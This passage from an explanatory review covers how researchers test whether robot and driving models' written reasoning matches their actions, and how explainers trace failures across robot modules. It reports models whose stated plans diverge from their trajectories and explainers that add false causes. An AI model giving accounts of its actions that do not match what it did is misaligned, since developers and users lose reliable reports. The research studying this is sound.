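Gemini was the judge, but it had also written the example reasons and labelled the data that Pinocchio learned from, so some of the improvement may reflect a better fit to Gemini's standards. To test those standards, four people labelled 100 traces. Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini's average kappa with individual people ranged from 0.385 to 0.720, compared with 0.475 to 0.685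 between people. Gemini did worst at judging whether the scene supports the justification, which people also found difficult.

These figures are decent for a single check, but if errors were independent, Gemini and the majority would agree on all five checks for only about 56% of traces. The errors are probably related, so the true figure is likely higher. The rise from 27.7% to 61.4% is large enough to take seriously, but the four-point lead over the rival AI judge is less convincing.

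Foutter and colleagues then used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. Each hazard should have changed both the reasons and the trajectory. The Pinocchio-trained model gave appropriate reasons in 18.2% of scenes and an appropriate trajectory in 31.8%. Both were appropriate and matched each other in only 7.6%. The best result among the other models was 4.6%, from a later Alpamayo model. When shown an added cyclist, that later model's stated plan was to yield, but its planned trajectory steered without slowing down.

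Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes it means five successes against three. If the Pinocchio-trained model's reasons and trajectories had responded to hazards independently of each other, both would have been appropriate in about four scenes by chance. The result is therefore little evidence that mentioning a hazard led the car to avoid it. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores may also reflect the unfamiliar images more than the models' driving ability.

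### Changing the text

Duan and colleagues tested a robot arm's reasoning by interrupting it. They stopped the model after i steps of text, made it output a movement A_i immediately, and compared this with the movement A that followed the full trace:

`AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁`

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two movements. A large value suggests that the missing text mattered, so Duan and colleagues call this measure "action faithfulness".

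The score was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, so the model would have moved in much the same way without the text. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the original model, which had learned to act without reasoning. Scores were higher when they stopped the text partway through, so the measure may partly reflect disruption from the unfinished text. The measure also cannot separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of having any text there.

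The researchers had a practical reason to measure action faithfulness, because writing the full trace took about five seconds per movement in simulation. Their fastest version cut this to 0.7 seconds by letting the robot act while it updated the text in the background, but it generally scored lower on action faithfulness, probably because the reasoning lagged behind the movements. Anyone who later read its log could find a movement next to reasons the model wrote for an earlier moment.

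Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, directly tested the content of a model's reasoning trace. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes a trace before every ten movements, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the robot could not tell from the image which one to do. In some trials they replaced object names in the instruction, the trace, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

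| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct trace inserted | 59.3% |

In the last row, the robot could find the real goal only in the inserted trace. The trace raised success on all ten tasks, so the text clearly influenced the movements. But the influence was weaker than Trinh and colleagues had predicted. They expected the correct trace to bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, and it fell 38 points short.

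The trace's influence also depended on the task. In an earlier run, swapping objects in the trace lowered the score by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the robot could infer more of what to do from the scene or a fixed type of goal. The same model's trace may therefore be a large part of the real reason in one task and nearly irrelevant in another. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports worse results from causal tests, in which leading models fell back on memorised movements and superficial visual cues.

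Studies of driving models seem to conflict on whether a model's stated reasoning affects its decisions. Lin and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning trace with a wrong one, and its score for choosing a direction fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Just reversing words like "left" and "right" in the model's own trace reduced the score to 16.80%. By contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning barely changed two driving models' trajectories, and calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

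The two results are for different outputs, which probably explains much of the conflict. Lin and colleagues found a large effect on the model's choice between navigation commands. When the same model output a path, the wrong trace raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and the reversed directions raised it only to 1.88. Written reasons may control the next command and still have little effect on the path.

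Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared four driving models more carefully in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Any change of wording might disturb a network a little, so they also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

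For a model called AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its content. On one dataset, deleting the trace moved the path by 0.45 metres more than a paraphrase did, while replacing the decision with a wrong one moved it by only 0.20 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 metres. Alpamayo-1.5, the later version of NVIDIA's model, responded more to content. Changing the text's meaning moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did.

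Manalu and colleagues then left the traces unedited and checked whether each car's path ended on the side the model had stated. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore described its movements more accurately, even though it had less influence on them. This is close to the case that consistency checks cannot detect, where the text matches the movement but does little to cause it.

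The direction test may be unfair to Alpamayo, however. Its traces often mention small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of the lane by the end of the path. On a bend, following the road can also leave the car on the other side. AutoVLA's score is easier to interpret because its left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart.

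In a further test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the object, so the text was responding to the scene. But in one case, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right because of a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path hardly changed.

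### Choosing a movement that fits the words

If a robot's written plan is often right but its movements are wrong, one remedy is to make the robot follow the plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their robot-arm model wrote correct plans for all the familiar tasks they tested, and that most failures came from the movements. For instance, the model might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

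Their method works while the robot is running:

1. The model writes its next sub-task, such as picking up the soup.
2. It proposes several different sequences of movements for that sub-task.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would turn out.
4. A separate vision-language model compares the predicted outcomes with the text, and the robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks.

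The check also makes the trace more faithful, in a limited way. If the robot rejects a sequence because it would pick up the cream cheese, the written plan is part of the reason for what it does next. The text still doesn't explain how the network came up with the candidate sequences, and the check can't help if all of them are bad. The method also needs a simulator that predicts outcomes correctly, which is harder to provide in a home kitchen than on a benchmark.

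### Looking inside the network

Some newer models leave little or no text to check. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes one that saves time by replacing written reasoning with compact internal "thought steps". *TacitVLA* (2026) describes another that learns from reasoning text but writes none during tasks that need no memory. To find the reasons for these robots' movements, people have to examine the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

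Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, did this for Alpamayo-1.5. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Of the car's planned paths, 58.1% entered the space the obstacle occupied. To test whether the network had failed to detect the obstacle, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting one fact from the network's activations. The probe distinguished scenes with and without the obstacle almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, the planned paths ran into it in every scene.

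Cercola and colleagues then changed the model's inputs one at a time in ordinary driving scenes. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning trace had the smallest effect. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of traces in which the model wrote that it should stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

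The model could brake, however. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and guided the path generator towards stopping in time, without changing any weights, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In a separate simulation with repeated replanning, the car needed to brake in 24 runs. It hit a stopped vehicle in 13 of them without this guidance and in none with it.

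A developer who read only the traces would have concluded that the car had detected the hazard and was going to stop. The fault was a weak connection between what the network detected and the path it produced, and finding it required experiments on the network. All the hazards were simulated, so the collision rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen on a road.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, as the obstacle experiment illustrates. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that establishing a causal role requires an intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), researchers identified patterns of activation related to concepts such as speed and direction, then changed the robot's behaviour by altering those patterns while it was running. This applies the overwriting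 test to the network's internal state instead of its text. Probes remain useful for less demanding jobs, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses them as a lightweight monitor of a general-purpose robot model called π0.5.

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, can find things nobody specified in advance. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this is necessary because a robot model represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations as a longer list of "features", almost all of them zero at any moment, from which it can approximately reconstruct them. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing, such as the gripper closing.

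Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, and that interpretation can be wrong. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tries to reduce the guesswork by matching features to events in recordings of the robot's behaviour. It also warns that features may not be cleanly separated, because a robot can complete a task without having learned any general concept of it. Research on these models' internals is at an early stage. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), no one had systematically studied how they internally process a changed instruction, which is one of the simplest things a user might ask about.

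## Tracing a failure through a robot made of many parts

Even a complete explanation of one neural network would explain only part of what most robots do. Suppose someone asks Love and colleagues' home assistant why it did not go to the kitchen. The task planner may have left the kitchen out, furniture may have blocked the way, or the robot may have been plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. The planner outputs a list of skills, while the navigation software logs text about maps and paths. Someone has to find the part responsible before they can explain what happened, and sometimes the fault is in the connection between two parts.

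### Faults between modules

Much robot software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs, or nodes, exchange messages over named channels. If a programmer misspells a channel's name, the receiving node gets no data, even if both programs are otherwise correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects and identified 364 faults in how parts interacted with each other, with the hardware or with the surroundings. That is about 26%, and probably an undercount, because they searched by keyword and dropped reports they could not fully understand. In one example, a robot kept moving after it hit an obstacle because a request to cancel its task had crashed the control module. A user asking why it did not stop might well suspect the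 collision sensor.

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe a similar puzzle with one of Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Under a reduced speed limit, the truck stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly went too fast, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge. The person who reported the failure had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. The route planner could truthfully have reported that no drop-off had been detected ahead, but that explanation would not have led anyone to the speed threshold.

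Counting failures doesn't help much with tracing their causes. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a failure rate without recorded causes does not show whether developers should improve the model or its connection to the robot. If a model correctly predicts how an object should move but the gripper slips, the main failure is in the execution. A second cause may be that nobody allowed for the different way this gripper makes contact, so a developer who wants a single root cause may have to choose between two correct answers.

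### What "I observed it" leaves out

In the Baxter, the difficult boundary is between vision and logic, where belief tracing stops. In the Baxter trials, recognition of spatial relations was wrong about 15% of the time. A plan for a small stack might depend on three such relations. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be:

`0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61`

In the other 39% of cases, at least one of the robot's reasons would be false. The errors are probably not independent, because one bad camera view can affect several relations at once. If the errors always occurred together, all three relations would be right 85% of the time.

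Reporting each statement's probability would only partly help. If three independent statements each have a probability of 0.91, they all pass the Baxter's threshold of 0.9, but the chance that all three are true is about 0.75. The robot never calculates this combined probability because it checks each statement separately. The individual probabilities may also be too high. An error rate of 15% is more than one would expect from statements that are at least 90% likely, unless many of the errors came from estimates below the threshold.

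The logic can represent one kind of uncertainty. If an unreliable sensor leaves the robot unsure whether it is holding a book, that belief is "unknown". A rule stops the robot from putting down an object unless it knows it is holding that object, and the robot can give this as its reason for waiting.

The arm also makes mistakes, at a similar rate of about 15%. When a block ends up in the wrong place, the error could plausibly have come from either vision or the arm, and belief tracing does not examine either one.

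### One language model for the whole robot

One way to trace a failure across a robot's parts is to turn everything the robot recorded into text and have a language model read it. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses three levels of summary to do this. The lowest describes the objects, their states and positions, and any sounds. The middle one keeps only the moments when something changed or the robot finished a sub-goal. The highest keeps only the scene at the end of each sub-goal.

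GPT-4 starts at the highest level and checks whether each sub-goal succeeded. If one failed, it reads the earlier events to find out why. If they all succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one simulated task, a robot tried to put a pot of water on the stove at 00:44, but its gripper was empty. The event summary showed that something had dropped at 00:36, while the robot was moving. GPT-4 correctly answered that the robot had dropped the pot. A summary of only the final scene would have shown the empty gripper but not the cause.

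Human evaluators judged 88.4% of the explanations of simulated execution failures to be correct and informative, compared with 68.8% for real execution failures. The simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object, so the lower figure is a better estimate for a robot that has to rely on its own vision. That figure is imprecise, though, because it appears to come from only 16 explanations, 11 of which were judged correct and informative.

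The summary's design greatly affected accuracy. When GPT-4 condensed the observations itself, accuracy on real execution failures fell to 37.5%. In one case, its summary included the robot's failure to pick up an egg but left out the cause, which was that the fridge was closed. Removing the sound reduced accuracy to 50%.

The explanations also helped the robot recover. In simulation, a language model's plans to correct execution failures succeeded 79.1% of the time with an explanation and 41.9% without one. However, recovering from a dropped pot does not fix whatever made the robot drop it. Liu and colleagues say their method is less effective for faults in low-level control, which descriptions of objects and their positions may not reveal. In the real-world tests, a person steered the arm by remote control to imitate a robot's policy, so the explanations described what had gone wrong but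 could not explain a decision by the robot.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, built a similar system called RONAR for a mobile robot doing housework. They name three obstacles: the data come in different forms, the sensors record at different rates, and there is too much data. RONAR first aligns the data into frames 0.2 seconds apart, using the reading nearest in time from each sensor. It then selects "key events", moments when the planner changes state or when enough movement has built up in the camera images and joints. A language model summarises the surroundings, the robot's body and the plan separately, then combines the summaries into a narration.

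Keeping only the frames that show key events can discard the moment of failure. An average run had about 1,018 frames. Keeping 251 of them captured 74% of failures to within 1.5 seconds. The setting Wang and colleagues used kept about 30 frames and captured 62%, while the planner's state changes alone, about 12 frames, captured 57%. If storage allowed, keeping one frame every three seconds, about 68 per run, would capture every failure to within 1.5 seconds, but 30 evenly spaced frames would capture fewer than half. Later frames may still show evidence of a missed failure, such as an empty gripper.

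The intermediate summaries were still useful. RONAR explained failures 11% better than a language model that received the raw data, and 29% better than a model that also received images. In a study with 24 participants, adding plots of all the sensor readings to the video did not help people find or explain failures more accurately either. With RONAR's narration, they were about as accurate as with the video alone, but significantly faster.

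A language model may also misunderstand how the parts fit together. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested nine models with 1,230 questions about three robot systems. The models showed potential for helping engineers explore a system, but they made recurring mistakes about how its parts communicate. Those mistakes matter most for faults in the connection between parts, like the misspelled channel name.

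### A separate explainer for each module

HEXAR, which Love and colleagues published in January 2026, gives each module its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which one should answer. The selector first checks the latest plan. If a skill failed, it sends the question to that skill's explainer, and if the plan was invalid, it sends the question to the planner's. If it finds neither problem, a language model chooses an explainer from the wording of the question. The selector also gives the chosen explainer the task, the outcome of each skill and the relevant time period.

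The five explainers use quite different methods:

- **Task planner:** a language model reads the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each skill.
- **Navigation:** a language model reads the navigation log, after a filter has removed repetitive and irrelevant lines.
- **Asking people for help:** a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the skill to succeed.
- **Speech:** a template reports the one failure it covers, which is running out of time during a long utterance.
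- **Pizza recommender:** LIME, a method that ranks inputs by their influence on a decision, identifies the ingredient that mattered most.

Love and colleagues tested HEXAR in 20 situations on a real robot in a studio apartment. They caused problems by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting faulty plans. Each situation had three versions, with three questions about each version, for a total of 180 cases. The questions ranged from "What happened?" to specific ones about the problem. One baseline had a single language model read all the logs and settings. The other ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers.

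| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause without false statements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| One model reads everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |
| All five explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |

Running every explainer usually found the cause but often added a false one. In one case, the robot had not brought coffee because it was charging. The combined answer gave this reason but also claimed that the plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. Love and colleagues traced most of the combined method's poor results to the planner's explainer, which reported problems in plans that had none. A false reason like this might lead a developer to waste time on the planner, and it could do more harm in a dispute about who was at fault.

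The selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases. Its one mistake involved a plan that left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book. The user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" No skill had failed, so the language model relied on the question's wording and picked the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. The mistake was at least safe, because the explainer did not make up an obstacle.

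These results are strong for this robot, but the test suited the design. Each situation had one relevant module, and the selector's first rule is to query the skill that failed. With the haulage truck, a rule like that could easily have led to the speed control or the route planner. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended on each other very little. Three co-authors judged the answers, without knowing which method had produced each one. All the language models in the test were copies of phi4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger model might get more out of the full logs.

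### Several investigators for one incident

Seegers and colleagues tried a third design on 12 past incidents with Volvo's trucks. Ordinary software and a language model first condense the recording into a timeline and a snapshot of every subsystem. Four copies of a language model then investigate separately. One builds a tree of possible causes, one looks for alternatives, one follows messages through the code, and one checks recent changes to the software. If the person who reported the incident suggested a cause, only a fifth copy receives that suggestion. The system then merges and ranks the hypotheses, giving extra weight to any that several copies reached independently.

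In 10 of the 12 incidents, one of the top three hypotheses named a file that engineers later changed to fix the problem. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8. A difference of two incidents could easily be chance, but the ramp case shows how the separation can help. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory about speed control. In the larger system, a copy that had not seen the theory traced the overspeed to the disabled terrain search. This hypothesis ranked third because no other copy had found it.

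The system was better at finding the right file than at explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes judged the top three explanations for each incident. One accepted an explanation in 9 incidents and the other in 4. In 3 incidents, the system named a correct file or module, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. The timeline was more dependable, and both engineers found that it narrowed the search to the right area in 8 incidents.

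### What the robot has to record

None of these designs can recover information that the robot never recorded. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model may make up an answer when it lacks the relevant data. To find out which data a household robot needs, they showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing chores and collected the questions they would want to ask the robot. The 1,893 usable questions fell into 12 categories.

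The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8%. Some questions need much more than a list of completed tasks, as these examples from the dataset show:

| Question | What a truthful answer requires |
|---|---|
| What temperature did you cook the food at? | The settings the robot used, with times |
| Did you check the smoke alarm before you started cooking? | A complete record of checks, so that a missing entry means there was no check |
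| Are there any foods that have expired? | Observations of things that were not part of the task |
| Why did you throw away the milk instead of asking me first? | The options the robot considered and the beliefs behind its choice |
| How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? | The source of the belief, and preferably its probability |
| What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | A way to predict the robot's own behaviour |

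The smoke alarm question is hard to answer if the log has no entry for a check, because the robot may have skipped the check or made it without recording it. The robot could honestly answer "no" only if it always logged its checks. Otherwise it would have to say that it did not know.

Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions, from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems and how the robot would handle them came first, with an adjusted average of 4.01. Why-questions came second to last with 3.58, even though the field has concentrated on them. Questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings came last with 3.53, which is still above the middle of the scale.

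The ranking is less informative about accidents, because the videos showed robots completing chores and only a few of the written reports included failures such as a broken plate. Someone who has just watched a robot fold a shirt has little reason to ask why. Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add videos of robots making errors, which might well lead people to rank why-questions higher. Only four of the participants had programmed a robot, so the ratings are also little guide to what developers need.

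People who read a report of what the robot had done while they were out asked about execution details 36% of the time, compared with 16% for those who watched a video. An owner who was away during an accident would presumably depend on the log even more.

### The cost of logs and answers

A truck can record gigabytes of data in a few minutes of driving, far too much to give a language model directly. In an early version of the Volvo system, each copy of the model searched the recording itself, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Doing most of that work once, with ordinary software, cut the cost to $8.69. The single agent cost $0.94. Seegers and colleagues consider both lower figures small compared with an engineer's time, but a household robot that answers questions all day would need something much cheaper.

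The drawback of this saving is that the software that prepares the timeline looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it can miss a message that never arrived or a wrong value within the usual range. A misspelled channel name, for example, could stop a message from arriving. The investigating models can still query the full recording for missing information, but only if something prompts them to.

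Answering quickly matters more when a person is standing in front of the robot. Wang and colleagues say that RONAR's two rounds of summarising make it slow enough to affect the user's experience. HEXAR is faster because it normally runs one explainer instead of five. It also works with a robot's existing logs, which makes it easy to add, but its answers then can't be more detailed than those logs. Love and colleagues recommend continuously recording key events from sensing, decisions and movement, since nobody can predict every question.

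### When the software has changed

A robot may receive an update between an incident and the first question about it. If developers have retrained the vision network, running it on the saved image shows only what the new network detects. To find out what the robot detected at the time, an investigator needs the old network, the threshold for accepting its estimates, and the software that prepared the image. Storing each released version once should take little space compared with gigabytes of driving data, as long as every recording is labeled with the version that was running.

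The Baxter's rules can also change. A learned axiom gradually loses strength if the robot doesn't use or relearn it, and the robot eventually deletes it. If someone asks about an old decision after that, belief tracing with the current axioms may find no reason, or a different one. To recover the original reason, the robot would have to keep the axioms and answer set from the time of the decision.

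Software updates can also break the explainer. Seegers and colleagues note that tools trained to spot unusual log entries become less accurate when new software produces unfamiliar messages. HEXAR's navigation explainer may have the same weakness, since it filters the log by known text patterns. In their own test, Seegers and colleagues restored the truck software to its state just before each fix to hide the solution from the language models. Anyone investigating an old incident would similarly need to restore the earlier software.

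An update does not prove that developers have found the cause. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) warns that retraining a whole robot model is expensive and may leave the fault in place. It argues that developers need to know which internal components caused a particular incident, whereas most tools for examining networks are designed to find patterns that hold across many cases. Running the old and new versions on the same recording gives a useful comparison only up to the first movement that differs. After that, the new version would have faced a different scene, so the recording can't show what it would have done next.

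## Finding and fixing faults in planners and their knowledge

When a robot's knowledge consists of written rules, repairing it can be quite simple in principle. If an action has an unexpected result or an answer is wrong, someone finds the false or missing rule, fixes or adds it, and the planner computes a new plan. Finding the rule is usually the difficult step, and an explanation might help with it.

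### Correcting a medical program in 1975

The classic example is MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s that interviewed a doctor about a patient, inferred which bacteria were probably causing an infection, and recommended antibiotics. Randall Davis built a second program, TEIRESIAS, so that medical experts could correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session.

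MYCIN had named E. coli and Pseudomonas as the likely bacteria. The expert replied that Pseudomonas was wrong and that two others, Klebsiella and Proteus, were missing. They then traced the error as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong answer. Under this rule, certain laboratory findings are weak evidence for Pseudomonas if the organism's category is unknown.
2. The expert answered that the rule was correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out the category.
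3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have established that category, and marked the condition that had blocked each one.
4. The expert answered that both rules were correct and should not have applied to this patient either. A rule was therefore missing, and TEIRESIAS requested one that would give the right category in this case.

The expert typed the new rule in English and corrected the program's first interpretation of it. Similar rules usually include a condition about where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding one, and the expert accepted. When TEIRESIAS ran the case again, all three errors were gone. MYCIN could now infer the category, so Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the category to add the two missing bacteria.

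The Baxter's belief tracing has no equivalent of the third step. Its tree contains only axioms whose conditions are true, so it can explain a belief the robot has but not the absence of one it should have. TEIRESIAS could explain such absences because it also displayed the rules that had failed to apply.

Davis argued that experts find it much easier to say what a program missed in a particular case than to list everything it should know. This is plausible, but the session demonstrated the idea without testing it. Davis created the fault by deleting one rule and also acted as the expert, and nobody tried to fix the same fault without TEIRESIAS.

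The method also assumes that the program reasons correctly from its rules, so any fault must be in the rules. Davis thought the method was best suited to a nearly complete set of rules, and poorly suited to tasks such as scene recognition, which depend heavily on low-level signal processing. On a robot like the Baxter, the method would therefore not cover the vision system.

### How the Baxter learns a missing rule

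Sridharan's robot can do some of this repair without an expert, by comparing the result its axioms predict with what it observes.

If an expected effect does not appear, the robot probably lacks an executability condition. In Sridharan's example, the robot tried and failed to pick up a cup. It observed that the cup was heavy and its arm was light, and learned that a light arm cannot pick up a heavy cup. If an effect appears that no axiom predicted, the robot probably lacks a causal law, like the one it needed to explain why the white block was on the green can.

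Because one failure does not show which circumstances mattered, the robot simulates the same action from different starting states and records the relevant facts about each state and whether the mismatch occurs. It builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting these examples on the fact that best separates the mismatches from the rest. A branch such as "the arm is light and the cup is heavy" becomes a candidate axiom if nearly all the examples on it have the same outcome. The robot then discards candidates that new examples do not support and merges those that are nearly the same.

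To test this, Sridharan removed three executability conditions and two causal laws from the robot's knowledge and ran the learning program 20 times. Strict scoring counted an axiom as wrong if it contained any unnecessary condition. Under that scoring, precision (the share of learned axioms that were correct) was 69%, and recall (the share of missing axioms that the robot recovered) was 78%. When Sridharan ignored unnecessary conditions, precision rose to 96% and recall to 95%.

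The relaxed score is probably fairer for planning. One over-complicated axiom was that an object leaves the robot's hand when the robot puts it down, provided the robot is not holding something else. The robot holds only one object at a time, so the extra condition makes no difference to its plans. But a developer reading the rule might well wonder what the condition was for, and the robot might give the condition as a reason, so the strict score is more relevant for explanations.

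Sridharan then compared the robot's plans with and without the learned axioms. An optimal plan reaches the goal in the fewest possible actions.

| Plans | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 40% → 90% | 14% → 30% |
| Suboptimal | 11% → 10% | 46% → 70% |
| Incorrect | 49% → 0% | 40% → 0% |

Sridharan writes that the learned axioms reduced the number of suboptimal plans, but in simulation the share of suboptimal plans rose from 46% to 70%. The results still improved overall, because the incorrect plans disappeared and the share of optimal plans doubled. Presumably, many plans that would have failed now worked but took too many steps. According to Sridharan, almost every suboptimal plan was for a goal that the robot could reach only by making an exception to one of its defaults, such as the rule against putting large objects on small ones.

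A mismatch can also come from a mechanical failure instead of a missing axiom. The Baxter's arm is not very reliable, and if the cup slips, the expected effect doesn't appear. The researchers assume that such failures are rare and don't influence the learning. Requiring examples to agree gives some protection, but if the gripper always slipped on the same cup, the robot could still learn a false rule about cups.

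Vision errors create the same problem. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a robot planner that learned its rules from demonstrations. Of its failures during planning, 53.4% came from vision software misidentifying or mislocating objects, 33.3% from missing knowledge, and 13.3% from misunderstanding the goal. These percentages could come from as few as 15 failures, so they are rough, but a developer who changed a rule after every failure would often have changed the wrong thing.

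### What the self-repair proves

The robot repaired its own knowledge without any developer reading an explanation. The results are therefore good evidence that a robot can repair its own knowledge when that knowledge is explicit and inspectable, but only indirect evidence that explaining decisions to people helps them repair a robot.

Sridharan found that learning the missing axioms made the robot's explanations more accurate, which is the reverse of explanations helping to find missing axioms. An explanation probably would not have helped a developer find the missing rule about heavy cups. Before learning that rule, the Baxter would have explained correctly that it went to the kitchen to get a cup, and the developer would have had no reason to suspect a fault until the robot failed to lift the cup.

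Explanations should be more useful when a rule is present but false. Suppose the robot refuses to put a pitcher on a toy duck because the duck has an irregular surface, but the developer knows that this duck can hold a pitcher. The developer can then see from the explanation which rule to change. Sridharan's experiment removed correct axioms but did not insert false ones, so it did not test the faults that explanations are most likely to expose.

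### Whose model is wrong

With the duck, the explanation is useful because the developer and the robot disagree about the world. Model reconciliation is a method of explanation based on such disagreements. It uses two planning models, the robot's M_R and the person's M_H. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in M_R, but the person finds it odd because M_H allows a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, all consistent with M_R, that produces a new model M̂_H in which:

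`cost(π*, M̂_H) = the lowest cost of any plan in M̂_H`

For example, someone might ask why the robot went to a distant room for a cup when there was one nearby. If they did not know that the nearby cup was too heavy for the robot's arm, that fact alone would be a complete explanation. Once they add it to M_H, the long trip becomes the best plan in that model.

The explanation changes only the person's model. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) defines the person's model as an approximation of the robot's, but it drops the usual assumption that the robot already knows what the person believes. Instead, the robot finds out by proposing explanations and receiving replies. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) reasons in a footnote that if a robot knew its model was wrong, it would already have corrected it. The paper acknowledges that an explanation may lead to an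 "error report" if someone discovers that the robot's model is wrong.

The error report is the most valuable result for a developer. But comparing two models shows only where they differ, not which is right. For example, if a technician has fitted the robot with a stronger arm, the robot's rule about heavy cups is now false, and a person who accepted an explanation based on that rule would have replaced a true belief with a false one.

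The simplest test in this case is to have the robot try to lift the cup. Marfil and colleagues suggest that sharing a robot's explanations with people validates them, so the robot can then add them to its knowledge. People can catch some mistakes, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial, since they may accept a false rule that sounds plausible. When a trial would be dangerous, a developer may have to rely on old recordings or a simulator, which can also be wrong.

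Other rules describe what a designer wants instead of how the world works. If a chatbot's rules prevent a conversation that its designer meant to allow, the designer's model is right by definition. Chatbots are therefore an easier place to try debugging with explanations.

### Debugging a model that has no plan

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2020) built *D3WA+*, a debugging tool for such designers. (This group is separate from Sridharan's.) In the original D3WA system, a designer lists the actions a chatbot can take, along with each action's conditions and possible outcomes. A planner then combines them into a graph of all the possible conversations. One chatbot for car inspections had only eight variables and seven actions, but its graph had 63 nodes and 272 links.

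This saves the designer a lot of work but makes mistakes hard to find. If the designer leaves out a condition, the planner may report only that it found no solution. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models* (2023) notes that an unsolvable model is hard to debug because it produces no plan to inspect.

D3WA+ reverses model reconciliation, so that the machine's model changes to match the designer's. It mainly works by ignoring some variables and every condition that mentions them. This can only make the goal easier to reach, so if the simplified model has no solution, neither does the full one. The tool looks for the smallest set of variables that leaves the problem unsolvable and displays only that part of the model. It also takes a plan from a larger, solvable version and shows where the plan fails in the full model, and it identifies a subgoal that every solution would need but no plan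 can reach.

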